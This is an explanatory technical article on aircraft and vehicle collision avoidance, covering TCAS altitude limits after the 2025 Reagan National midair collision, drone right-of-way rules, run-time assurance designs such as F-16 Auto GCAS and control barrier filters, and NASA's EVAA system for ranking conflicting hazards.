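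*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes a method for checking whether a neural network's orders could lead to a collision. The method divides all possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, it finds every order the network might give and every cell the aircraft could then reach. If no sequence leads to a collision, the system is safe. Two systems passed, one that orders climbs and descents and one that orders turns. But both are simplified, open-source imitations of early ACAS X designs, so the proofs do not cover the real equipment.

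Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions and found that the ACAS Xu networks' own orders could lead to one. This was possible even with perfect sensors, a drone that follows every order immediately and another aircraft that flies straight. Real conditions are harder, so the result is strong evidence against the networks. It doesn't show that the original table or the current ACAS Xu standard is unsafe.

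### Why orders stop near the ground

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet with 64 people on board was about to land at Reagan National when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter carrying three. Everyone on both aircraft died.

The jet's TCAS II warned the crew 19 seconds before the collision but issued no avoidance instructions. TCAS blocks these instructions below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing, and the jet was already lower than that. Wagner (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the equipment worked as designed.

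TCAS blocks its strongest orders to descend below 1,450 feet because descending near the ground is dangerous. It also blocks orders to climb near the ground, to prevent needless alerts. When engineers set these altitude limits, aircraft waiting beside the runway could trigger orders in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders indicate whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these alerts can now be filtered out, but the NTSB found that nobody had ever adjusted the limits.

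The other layers had already failed. The helicopter's route passed close to the approach path, and its crew had taken responsibility for visual separation. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked much of the message. The warning in the jet did not include the helicopter's direction, and the airline's manual told crews not to manoeuvre on a warning alone. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew never realised they were about to collide.

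MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment, running each version at least 100 times with varying sensor errors. It counted near misses of no more than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The results compare each change with the equipment actually on board:

| Change | Reduction in near-miss risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS II gives orders down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
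| ACAS Xa on the jet gives orders down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Helicopter carries a draft version of ACAS Xr, with no change to the jet | More than 50% |

ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, is still in development. ACAS Xa has the same limits as TCAS II, so installing it without lowering those limits would not have produced an order either. According to Wagner, it would have warned the crew eight seconds earlier.

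These figures make a good case for lower limits, but they come from a single encounter and depend on pilots obeying every order. They don't show how many needless climbs lower limits would cause among the thousands of aircraft that land safely every day. A crew that breaks off a landing because of a false alarm has to rejoin busy traffic, which is also risky. To allow for this, the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS X and to require them only if they prove safe.

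The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failure to act on evidence of the risk, and heavy reliance on visual separation. It listed the limits of the alerting systems only as a contributing factor.

### New equipment after the collision

An earlier warning might have prevented the collision between the jet and the helicopter. The NTSB calculated which alerts the jet's crew would have heard with ADS-B In, equipment that receives position broadcasts and displays nearby traffic. The first alert would have come 59 seconds before the collision and described the traffic as straight ahead, low, three miles away and descending. A second would have come at 35 seconds. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position because its transponder had incorrect settings, but ground stations could have relayed its radar position to the jet.

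The helicopter's crew had tablets that could have shown an alert 48 seconds ahead. However, their helmets had no audio connection to the tablets, and Army pilots said that flying low along these routes left them no time to look at a screen.

Congress has since moved towards requiring ADS-B In. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that by mid-November 2026, House and Senate negotiators had agreed on the equipment but not on the rules for military aircraft. The negotiators announced a final agreement on 7 December. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) lists a narrower exemption for military flights that don't broadcast their position, under which routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify. The Black Hawk was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight, which Army procedures treated as sensitive.

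The bill would require most aircraft that already have to broadcast their position to add the receiving equipment by 31 December 2031, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). Larger passenger aircraft would need a system built into the cockpit, and some operators could get two more years. Congress had not passed the bill by 8 December.

ADS-B In would give crews much more time to look for other aircraft, but it doesn't provide avoidance instructions. Crews who see another aircraft too late, or not at all, still need instructions from TCAS or ACAS X on which way to go, so the bill doesn't remove the case for lower limits.

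### Who gives way to a drone

A small drone must currently give way to all other aircraft, but it has no pilot on board to look out for them. When it flies beyond its operator's sight, it needs detect and avoid, the ability to notice other air traffic and keep clear of it.

A small drone is usually too slow to outrun a light aircraft, but it doesn't have to move far. To avoid a near miss as Lincoln Laboratory defined it, the drone must be more than 500 feet (152 m) away horizontally or 100 feet (30 m) vertically. Moving that far takes about 10 seconds, whether sideways at 15 m/s or downwards at 3 m/s. In the earlier example, an ADS-B receiver gave 5.5 minutes of warning, which is plenty of time for a remote operator to respond. A camera gave only 25 seconds. Allowing 10 seconds for the manoeuvre leaves 15 to confirm the detection, alert the operator and send a command, so it seems safer for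 the drone to act without waiting for the operator.

The hard case is therefore an aircraft that doesn't transmit. US rules have required ADS-B broadcasts in most controlled airspace since 2020, but not in much of the low-altitude airspace where small drones fly. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would partly address this by giving drones priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position by ADS-B or an approved alternative. According to Ryan, the exceptions are aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, the airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), and the most densely populated areas.

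AOPA, which represents private pilots, objects and wants to keep the existing principle that right of way depends on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wants drones to be required to detect all aircraft, whether or not they transmit. It argues that the drone industry has struggled to develop affordable ways to do this and that the industry wants crewed aircraft to carry the equipment instead. Reliable Robotics, which is developing uncrewed aircraft and a detect and avoid system, told AIN (2026) that it wants more aircraft to transmit and suggested rebates to encourage their owners.

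Transmitters would probably help more than any sensor that fits on a small drone, since they give minutes of warning instead of seconds. But the priority rule has a serious weakness, because a pilot would have to see a drone to give way to it. AIN reports that the proposal would not allow these drones to broadcast by ADS-B themselves. A drone 2 m across looks as large at 360 m as a light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan does at 2 km. At 60 m/s, the pilot covers those 360 m in six seconds. The rule can settle who was at fault, but a drone that relied on it would have no protection against a pilot who never saw it.

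More than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments on Part 108 concerned right of way, according to DroneXL (2026). The FAA reopened the question for comment in January 2026 and sent a final rule for government review in July. It then missed the legal deadline of 7 December, and the rule was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the FAA issues the final rule, the existing right-of-way rule applies.

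## Handing control to a safety function

Once the measured risk crosses its threshold, the vehicle has to transfer control from the software carrying out the trip to a function that only avoids harm. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon considered the same problem in people. He argued that to survive, a mind that mostly does one thing at a time needs some part that keeps watching for urgent needs during the main task and can interrupt that task and set it aside. He linked emotion closely to such interruptions.

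Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built mobile robots with layered control systems, which he described in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). The lowest layer kept the robot from touching anything, the next made it wander and the one above made it explore. All the layers ran at once, so the robot still avoided obstacles if the exploring software failed. But a higher layer could override the commands of a lower one, so the robot's task could take priority over avoiding obstacles. A car or an aircraft needs the opposite arrangement, with a simple safety layer that can overrule the complicated software above it.

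### Simplex and run-time assurance

Control engineers call this arrangement Simplex, and the broader term is run-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name Simplex to a 1998 paper and the aerospace version to a 2001 paper that summed up the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". Auto GCAS, which keeps F-16s from hitting the ground, has the same four parts, although its nominal controller is a person.

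| Part | What it does | In the F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller | Pursues the task, without proof that it is safe | The pilot |
| Monitor | Checks whether the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit | Compares a predicted escape path with the terrain |
| Switch | Chooses whose commands the vehicle follows | Takes over from the pilot until the path is clear |
| Recovery controller | Keeps the vehicle safe and ignores the task | Rolls upright and pulls up |

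The main advantage of a Simplex design is that engineers don't have to prove the most complicated part, the nominal controller, safe. In commercial aviation, a potentially catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can show through flight tests that a large neural network meets that standard. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that a Simplex design moves the burden of proof to the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller. The developer can then update the nominal controller without repeating that proof. The paper also cautions that the nominal controller still has to be reasonably good, and that if a simple controller could do the whole job, the extra parts only add cost and more things that can fail.

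ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) standardizes the pattern for drones. It adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor or the recovery controller uses them. For example, the input manager can compare separate measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the safety parts must meet the level of assurance that the nominal controller's job would otherwise require.

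In every situation where the nominal controller operates, the vehicle also needs a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery controller that works. If either is missing, the developer has to build it or keep the vehicle out of that situation. For example, a car that can recover only by stopping in its lane has a monitor and a working recovery controller almost everywhere, but stopping on a level crossing does not make it safe.

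### Switching while there is still a way out

Simplex works only if the switch happens while the recovery controller can still keep the vehicle safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A monitor that checks only for a collision, or only for distance without considering speed, is useless. The monitor has to check whether the vehicle is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the recovery controller can keep it safe from then on.

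In the simplest version, the monitor does this in every cycle:

1. It predicts where the vehicle would be one step later if it followed the nominal controller's command.
2. It checks whether the recovery controller could keep the vehicle safe from there.
3. If so, it lets the command through. If not, the recovery controller takes over immediately.

The proof that this works is short and assumes that the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. If the monitor accepts a command, it has checked that the next state is also recoverable. If the monitor rejects the command, the recovery controller starts from a recoverable state and keeps the vehicle safe. The proof holds for any nominal controller, however badly it behaves.

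The argument depends on the prediction being right and the handover being instant, and neither is true of a real vehicle. Engineers allow for this by making the monitor act earlier. In this example, a car approaches a wall at 50 km/h, and each row adds one allowance to those above it.

| Allowance | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| None: instant braking at 8 m/s² | 12.1 m |
| Braking starts 0.2 s after the check | 14.8 m |
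| The planner may be accelerating at 2 m/s² in the meantime | 15.6 m |
| The brakes may manage only 6 m/s² | 19.8 m |
| The wall may be 0.5 m closer than measured | 20.3 m |

The margin adds 8 m, or about 0.6 s of driving, and uncertainty about the brakes accounts for half of it. If the brakes are good and the other errors don't occur, the car stops 5.5 m short of the wall. If the planner was about to brake at 18 m, the safety function would have taken control from it unnecessarily. A larger margin therefore improves safety but causes more false activations, as a lower braking threshold does.

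For a car approaching a wall, engineers can use a formula to work out the recoverable states in advance. This is usually impractical for an aircraft because there are too many variables, so the monitor simulates the recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It checks that the manoeuvre ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or circling at a safe height for an aeroplane. The prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead the monitor simulates.

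Another advantage of simulation is that even the recovery controller doesn't have to be trustworthy. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which an unproven program only proposes escape paths, and a monitor checks each one. If the program fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last path that passed the check.

None of this helps if the danger appears too late for the vehicle to recover, as when the pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of the car. The proof covers that case only if the monitor was already treating the hidden space as possibly occupied.

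### How Auto GCAS saves an F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor called three times over the radio for him to recover, and a recorded voice in the cockpit told him to pull up. At about the time of the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

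Before Auto GCAS, engineers spent decades trying cockpit warnings, including voice alerts. They put six warning systems on the F-16, Air Force Magazine reports, without changing the accident rate per flight hour. A warning can't help a pilot who is unconscious or too disoriented to respond. The systems also warned so early that conscious pilots found them annoying, ignored them or switched them off. Auto GCAS had to be able to fly the aircraft itself, and to take over late enough that pilots would leave it on.

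Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system finds its position on the map from GPS and the aircraft's motion sensors, then scans the map ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It also continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment. When that path, plus a safety buffer, touches the profile, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

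The calculation below shows why the system predicts a path instead of using a fixed height. It assumes an aircraft at a steady 400 knots over flat ground, which keeps diving for one second while it rolls upright and then pulls 5 g. The one second is an illustration. The height lost in the pull-up comes from the turning rate of an aircraft under a load of n times gravity:

height lost = (v²/g) · ln[(n − cos(dive angle)) / (n − 1)]

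| Dive angle | Lost while rolling | Lost in the pull-up | Lowest height to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 36 m | 16 m | 52 m |
| 30° | 103 m | 142 m | 245 m |
| 45° | 146 m | 305 m | 451 m |
| 60° | 178 m | 508 m | 686 m |

A system set to take control at a height of 450 m would interrupt every low-level flight and still fail to save a pilot in a 60-degree dive. The F-22 nevertheless uses a preset height. According to Air Force Magazine, the aircraft's programme office kept the automatic recovery but dropped the terrain scanning.

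In 1995, researchers studied how late an automatic recovery should start by having pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured the time available, meaning how much longer a pilot could wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. Pilots wouldn't let it fall below about 1.5 s. If the system takes over later than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it doesn't interrupt anything the pilot meant to do. Auto GCAS takes over with 0.25 to 0.8 s available. In the 45-degree dive above, that is 36 to 116 m of spare height, and too little time for a pilot to react and recover alone.

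Auto GCAS works in large part because of this gap between the flying pilots do on purpose and the flying that kills them. The gap is less clear for cars, because attentive drivers routinely pass within a metre or two of people who could step into the road.

#### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The designers ranked avoiding the ground last among their three requirements, which looks odd for a collision avoidance system. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the first requirement is that the system must not make the aircraft lose control or put it or its pilot in danger. The second is that it must let the pilot fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation.

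Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre, or if a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a faulty motion sensor, for example, it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying or turn the whole system off.

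The ranking seems right for this aircraft, even though the system will sometimes not intervene when a jet is about to crash. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The pilots also trusted it partly because it always responds the same way, which is how they had been trained to respond.

An override could in principle defeat the system, but a conscious pilot can also improve the recovery. One pilot pulled 7 g instead of 5 and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than Auto GCAS would have alone, according to Air Force Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the student over Arizona regained consciousness during the recovery and also pulled harder.

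#### The record so far

In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. If those tests were representative, the failure rate is probably below about 0.2% per recovery. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which an F-16 pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

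The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since 2014, according to the latest count, which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave at a conference. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports this count and adds that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s. The Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, so by that count it has already saved more lives than expected. The count is again the developer's own, but the system records data about every recovery it makes. The US Navy is also about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026).

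### Giving control back

Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is on a path that clears the terrain, and notifies the pilot that the recovery has ended. Timing the return of control needs as much care as the takeover. A recovery controller that keeps control too long interrupts the vehicle's task and may carry it into another danger. If it returns control too early, the nominal controller may repeat the command that caused the trouble.

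The worst result is rapid switching back and forth, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the car approaching the wall has a monitor that uses a cautious braking figure of 6 m/s², while the brakes deliver 8. A faulty planner keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s². The monitor takes over when the distance to the wall falls below the assumed stopping distance, v²/12, and returns control when the distance exceeds it again. Because the brakes are better than assumed, braking restores the margin between the two distances, but only a quarter as fast as accelerating reduces it. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the car accelerates for 0.1 s and then brakes at full force for about 0.4 s, repeating this cycle roughly twice a second until it stops. The car stops before the wall, but the ride is jerky, the brakes wear and drivers behind can't tell what the car is doing.

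Hysteresis slows the switching by using a different threshold for releasing control than for taking it. For example, the monitor might take over when the margin reaches zero and release control only when it is back to 5 m. The switching still continues if the planner keeps issuing the same command. Latching is more reliable because the recovery controller keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as the car standing still, a fixed time passing or a person checking the fault. Auto GCAS latches until the path is clear, which works because the pilot usually wants to avoid a crash and won't dive at the same hill again.

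A planner that has just steered towards a wall because it failed to detect it will probably do so again as soon as it regains control. ASTM lets the monitor return control once the nominal controller's behaviour has become acceptable, which is a stronger condition than the danger having passed. The monitor can test for this by checking the planner's commands while the recovery controller still controls the vehicle. The planner also needs to make a new plan from the vehicle's current position and speed, because the old plan started from different ones.

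### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the planner's command completely. A filter instead finds the safe command closest to the one the planner wanted. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, a number that is positive while the vehicle has margin to spare and zero at the boundary of the recoverable states. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + k·h ≥ 0

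where k is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition limits how fast the margin may shrink. Far from the boundary, h is large and almost any command is allowed. At the boundary, h is zero and the margin may not shrink at all. More general versions replace k·h with another function that is zero at h = 0 and rises with h. If u is the command that the vehicle follows, the filter solves

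minimize (u − planner's command)² subject to dh/dt + k·h ≥ 0

For the car and the wall, u is the car's acceleration, D the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the hardest possible braking. A suitable barrier function is

h = 2aD − v²

which is zero when the distance left exactly equals the stopping distance. The distance alone wouldn't do, because its rate of change is simply −v, and the filter can't change the speed instantly. Since D shrinks at the rate v and v changes at the rate u, dh/dt is −2v(a + u). Putting this into the inequality gives

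u ≤ k(2aD − v²)/2v − a

The table shows how hard a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at each distance if the planner wants to hold its speed and a is 8 m/s². The values exclude the effect of latency.

| Distance to wall | Switch at the last moment | Filter, k = 1 per second | Filter, k = 4 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 m | 0 | 0.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 20 m | 0 | 3.4 m/s² | 0 |
| 15 m | 0 | 6.3 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |
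| 12.1 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

A car with the gentler filter (k = 1) would never reach 12.1 m at 50 km/h, because it would already have slowed down. The braking builds up smoothly, so there is no chatter. However, the filter starts to intervene at 26 m, more than twice as far out as the switch. Engineers call such filters minimally invasive because they intervene little at any instant, but the effect over the whole approach can be larger. If a planner was set to brake firmly at 20 m, the filter would have restricted its options well before then.

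Filters suit machines that must constantly work close to limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can submit a program over the internet to control a group of small robots. The staff can't check every program for collisions, so a barrier filter adjusts the commands as the robots move, and most experiments run almost as intended.

The guarantee holds only if there is always an allowed command that satisfies the inequality. With several barriers at once, there may be none, so the filter still needs a recovery controller as a backup. Any error in the model also affects the filter. If the model assumes the brakes can deliver 8 m/s² but an icy road limits them to 2 m/s², the filter will let the car get much too close. Robust versions require the inequality to hold for every disturbance within a stated range, but they interfere even earlier.

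The choice between an abrupt switch and a filter matters much less in a sudden emergency than the literature on filters might suggest. If a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, both brake as hard as possible. The filter is better when a danger develops over several seconds. The abrupt switch is better for a fighter pilot flying low on purpose, because a filter would push against the stick long before it needed to.

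### Independent checkers beside learned planners

Simplex suits self-driving software, where the planner is a neural network that nobody can fully verify. Developers therefore put a simpler checker beside the planner.

*Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes a safety layer, built to F3269, that sits between the flight controls and Hivemind, the AI pilot from the US defence company Shield AI. In an August 2025 test with a small remote-control aircraft, Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain, and the layer intervened and prevented the impact. The test shows that the parts work together, but Logan doesn't report the number of runs or how often the layer intervened unnecessarily.

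Automatic emergency braking in road vehicles already works this way, with a human as the nominal controller. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on run-time assurance for driving concerns immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking higher-level commands, for example to see whether a command would leave the vehicle unable to complete its remaining stops.

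Companies differ in which parts of the system they make independent. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has described a collision avoidance system that runs in parallel with its main driving software and can stop the vehicle if it finds an obstacle in the planned path. NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, pairs an end-to-end neural network with a conventional driving system that acts as a guardrail. *The Safety Force Field* (2019), an earlier NVIDIA paper, describes a checker much like the one in Auto GCAS. The checker predicts the space each road user would pass through if everyone started braking now, and acts before those spaces overlap.

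Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is also a check that engineers can apply to any planner's output. The company has built two separate sensing systems, one that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. In a more recent design, one system produces an answer, a second checks whether it is valid, and a third supplies the fallback if it isn't. The car should then make an error only if two of the three fail at once.

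The benefit of a separate checker depends on its failures being independent of the planner's. Suppose a planner misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and its checker misses one in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss the same pedestrian in one case in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the planner's misses have a cause that also makes the checker fail, such as mud on a shared camera. Both then miss about one pedestrian in 9,200, or eleven times as many. Making the checker's software ten times better would barely help, because most of the remaining misses come from the shared camera.

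Two systems with separate sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply, a clock, an estimate of the car's position, or a mistaken assumption, such as that an unknown object is stationary. Volvo's emergency braking in Uber's test car had its own radar and software, which made it a good independent check, but Uber switched it off.

Auto GCAS largely avoids this difficulty because the ground doesn't move. Its monitor finds the terrain in a stored map and needs no sensor to detect it. A stored map doesn't show a child about to run into the road or a crane that went up two hours ago, so a monitor in a car or drone has to detect these dangers with sensors that can fail in the same rain or glare as the planner's. The F-16's record is therefore strong evidence for the switch and the recovery manoeuvre, but it is little evidence of whether a car's monitor will detect the danger.

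The two vehicles also need different responses when the monitor loses its data. Auto GCAS stops intervening and leaves the pilot to fly, as "do no harm" requires. In a car without a driver, that would leave an unproven planner in sole control, so the car has to slow down or stop while it still has enough working sensors to do so safely.

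## Ranking dangers that call for opposite actions

A vehicle with several monitors can get two alarms at once, and the manoeuvre that avoids one danger may lead into the other. Mark Skoog, who worked on Auto GCAS and later led autonomy research at NASA's Armstrong centre, describes such a case in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). One monitor turns the aircraft away from traffic. The other detects rocks in that direction and commands a turn back towards the traffic. If both commands reached the autopilot with equal force, they would cancel out and the aircraft would fly straight on.

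### NASA's Moral Compass

Skoog's team built the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a form of run-time assurance with a small monitor for each hazard, much as pilots are taught to check the ground, then the traffic, then the next thing. A single program could in principle watch for every hazard and work out the best response to all of them together, but Skoog rejected this because such a program would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to keep in check.

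In Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. An integrity manager checks that the sensor data are consistent.
2. Each monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to cross its own safety limit. If so, it chooses a manoeuvre and sends details of the predicted violation to a set of "rules of behavior".
3. The rules return a consequence, a score for how bad the outcome would be if that monitor did not get control.
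4. Each monitor sends its manoeuvre and score to a selector, the Moral Compass, which gives control to the monitor with the highest score.
5. A coupler translates the manoeuvre into commands for the aircraft's autopilot.

The Moral Compass only picks the largest number. The ethical values are all in the rules, which a regulator or developer can replace. Aviation Week gives the example of a drone that crosses open country and then loads local noise and privacy rules when it enters the airspace over Tulsa.

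The Resilient Autonomy project's rules put people above property and property above the mission, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*. The rules may sometimes let an uncrewed aircraft be damaged or destroyed to avoid hitting one with people aboard. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog accordingly labels an air collision "loss of life" and a collision with the ground "loss of property".

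Ranking a midair collision as worse than a crash into the ground makes sense for a drone over empty land. Over a town, the same crash could kill somebody, so its danger score has to depend on what is below. Airliners use the reverse ranking, with ground proximity warnings taking priority over TCAS instructions to avoid other aircraft, because hitting a mountain would kill everyone aboard.

### A worked example

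Suppose a drone is flying up a valley with a hillside ahead and to its left, and a light aircraft is approaching from its right. The rules score a collision with the aircraft at 1,000 and the loss of the drone at 10. The scores and probabilities in this example are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of hitting the aircraft | Chance of hitting the hill | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.5% | 90% | 5 + 9 = 14 |
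| Turn left, away from the traffic | 0% | 100% | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Turn right, away from the hill | 20% | 0% | 200 + 0 = 200 |
| Climb steeply | 0.2% | 30% | 2 + 3 = 5 |

If the monitors score only how bad each collision would be, the traffic monitor has the higher score, 1,000 to 10, so the drone turns left and hits the hill. It would do the same even if the chance of hitting the aircraft were one in a billion, so the scores should probably take likelihood into account.

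The ranking can easily go wrong if each monitor's score is based on the assumption that the drone will otherwise carry on. The traffic monitor then scores 0.5% of 1,000, or 5, and the terrain monitor scores 90% of 10, or 9. The terrain monitor gets control and turns the drone right, which is the worst of the four options. The assumption is wrong because if the traffic monitor loses, the drone will turn right. Scored on that basis, the traffic monitor wins by 200 to 10. But to calculate those scores, each monitor needs information about what the other would do, which undermines the separation that kept the monitors simple.

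Skoog doesn't explain in the interview how likelihood affects the scores. NASA later wrote that the Moral Compass decides by "weighing the odds of safety". Nagarajan and colleagues report that EVAA's designers proposed an initial risk-based scheme in 2020.

Picking the highest score can also go wrong with three monitors. Suppose one has a score of 10 and calls for a left turn, while the other two each have a score of 6 and call for a right turn. The first monitor gets control, so the drone turns left, avoiding 10 points of harm but incurring 12.

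#### Ties

If two monitors have the same score, the selector needs a fixed rule for choosing between them. The draft standard that Nagarajan and colleagues describe requires clear priority logic and a single, unambiguous instruction to the switch, but leaves the method to the designer. A simple list that ranks traffic before terrain, for example, would meet these requirements.

Near-ties are more troublesome because measurement errors can make the scores alternate between 99 and 101, and control may then switch rapidly back and forth between left and right. Hysteresis or latching can prevent this, as with a single monitor. The selector might keep its first choice until another scores 20% higher or the manoeuvre is complete.

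#### One manoeuvre for both dangers

The climb has the lowest expected harm in the table, but neither monitor requested it, so a selector that only chooses between their requests can't select it. A better selector would receive a list of acceptable manoeuvres from each monitor and choose one that appears on both. It would need the ranking only when the lists have nothing in common. A later diagram of EVAA in Skoog's slides includes "non-viable maneuvers by consequence", which suggests that monitors can also rule manoeuvres out.

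Whether one manoeuvre can avoid both dangers can depend on timing. EVAA's ground monitor, iGCAS, compares several escape paths, including climbs straight ahead, to the left and to the right. It acts only when the last usable path is about to meet the terrain, according to *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024). Waiting this long keeps false activations rare but leaves only one manoeuvre available. The selector is more likely to find a manoeuvre that suits both dangers if it can retrieve the remaining paths before that point.

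Skoog now leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which is working with Shield AI on a similar system. In a November 2025 flight that Logan describes, a Bearhawk 5 light aircraft had traffic on its right and terrain nearby, and avoided both by climbing while turning left. Logan doesn't say whether the software or a pilot flew the manoeuvre, or whether the monitors had called for different manoeuvres. The flight shows that one manoeuvre can avoid two dangers, but not how the system would choose if no manoeuvre avoided both.

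### How much testing the Moral Compass has had

NASA began flying EVAA in May 2017. In the first phase, NASA deliberately left the monitors unconnected to see how they would interact. Skoog's slides show conflicts between three functions: one followed the planned route, one kept the drone out of a no-fly zone, and one avoided the ground and a 600-foot obstacle. The slides list resolving these conflicts as an accomplishment but don't give the number of runs or failures.

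The team planned to fly the HQ-90 next, a drone of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. The pandemic prevented those flights, so the researchers used simulators instead, some of them at home. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that EVAA resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards and handled complex situations in ways that could exceed human abilities. NASA says EVAA also avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" standards then under consideration for small drones. Its forced landings in rural and wilderness areas were at least as safe as those of a pilot with the aircraft in sight. The results are encouraging, but without figures it is hard to tell how difficult the conflicts were.

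Baccheschi and colleagues later flew EVAA on two full-size Sikorsky helicopters, which flew 71.7 hours in 23 missions between March 2022 and October 2023. EVAA connected the experimental software to the aircraft and steered them into precisely timed encounters. In separate tests, iGCAS responded to the water of Long Island Sound and to a virtual wall 3,000 feet high. But only one of the algorithms under test was active at a time, so the campaign did not test the ranking. The researchers list running several safety monitors together as future work.

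The evidence for the Moral Compass therefore comes mainly from its builders' accounts of the 2017 flights and the simulators. Nagarajan and colleagues, whose standard drew on EVAA, conclude that choosing between multiple monitors needs more research.

### Strict ranking and weighted sums

There are two common ways to compare options that affect people, property and the mission. Strict ranking compares the risk to people first. It considers property only if that risk is equal, and the mission only if property damage is equal too. A weighted sum converts everything into one total:

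cost = w₁ × expected deaths + w₂ × property damage + w₃ × delay

ACAS X uses weighted sums. In the earlier example, where the alert penalty was 2, one collision counted as much as 500 orders to manoeuvre.

In the valley, the two methods give different answers. Strict ranking selects the left turn because it is the only option with no risk to the people in the other aircraft. The weighted sum selects the climb, which carries a 1 in 500 chance of hitting that aircraft but a 70% chance of saving the drone. This choice looks indefensible, and it results from giving a mid-air collision a score of 1,000, which makes it only as bad as losing 100 drones. With a score above 3,500, the weighted sum would also select the left turn.

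#### The one-in-a-million flight

Strict ranking errs in the opposite direction, toward too much caution. Suppose a delivery flight has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on the ground, while leaving the drone in its hangar has none. Strict ranking would keep the drone in its hangar whatever it was carrying, and would ground every other flight for the same reason.

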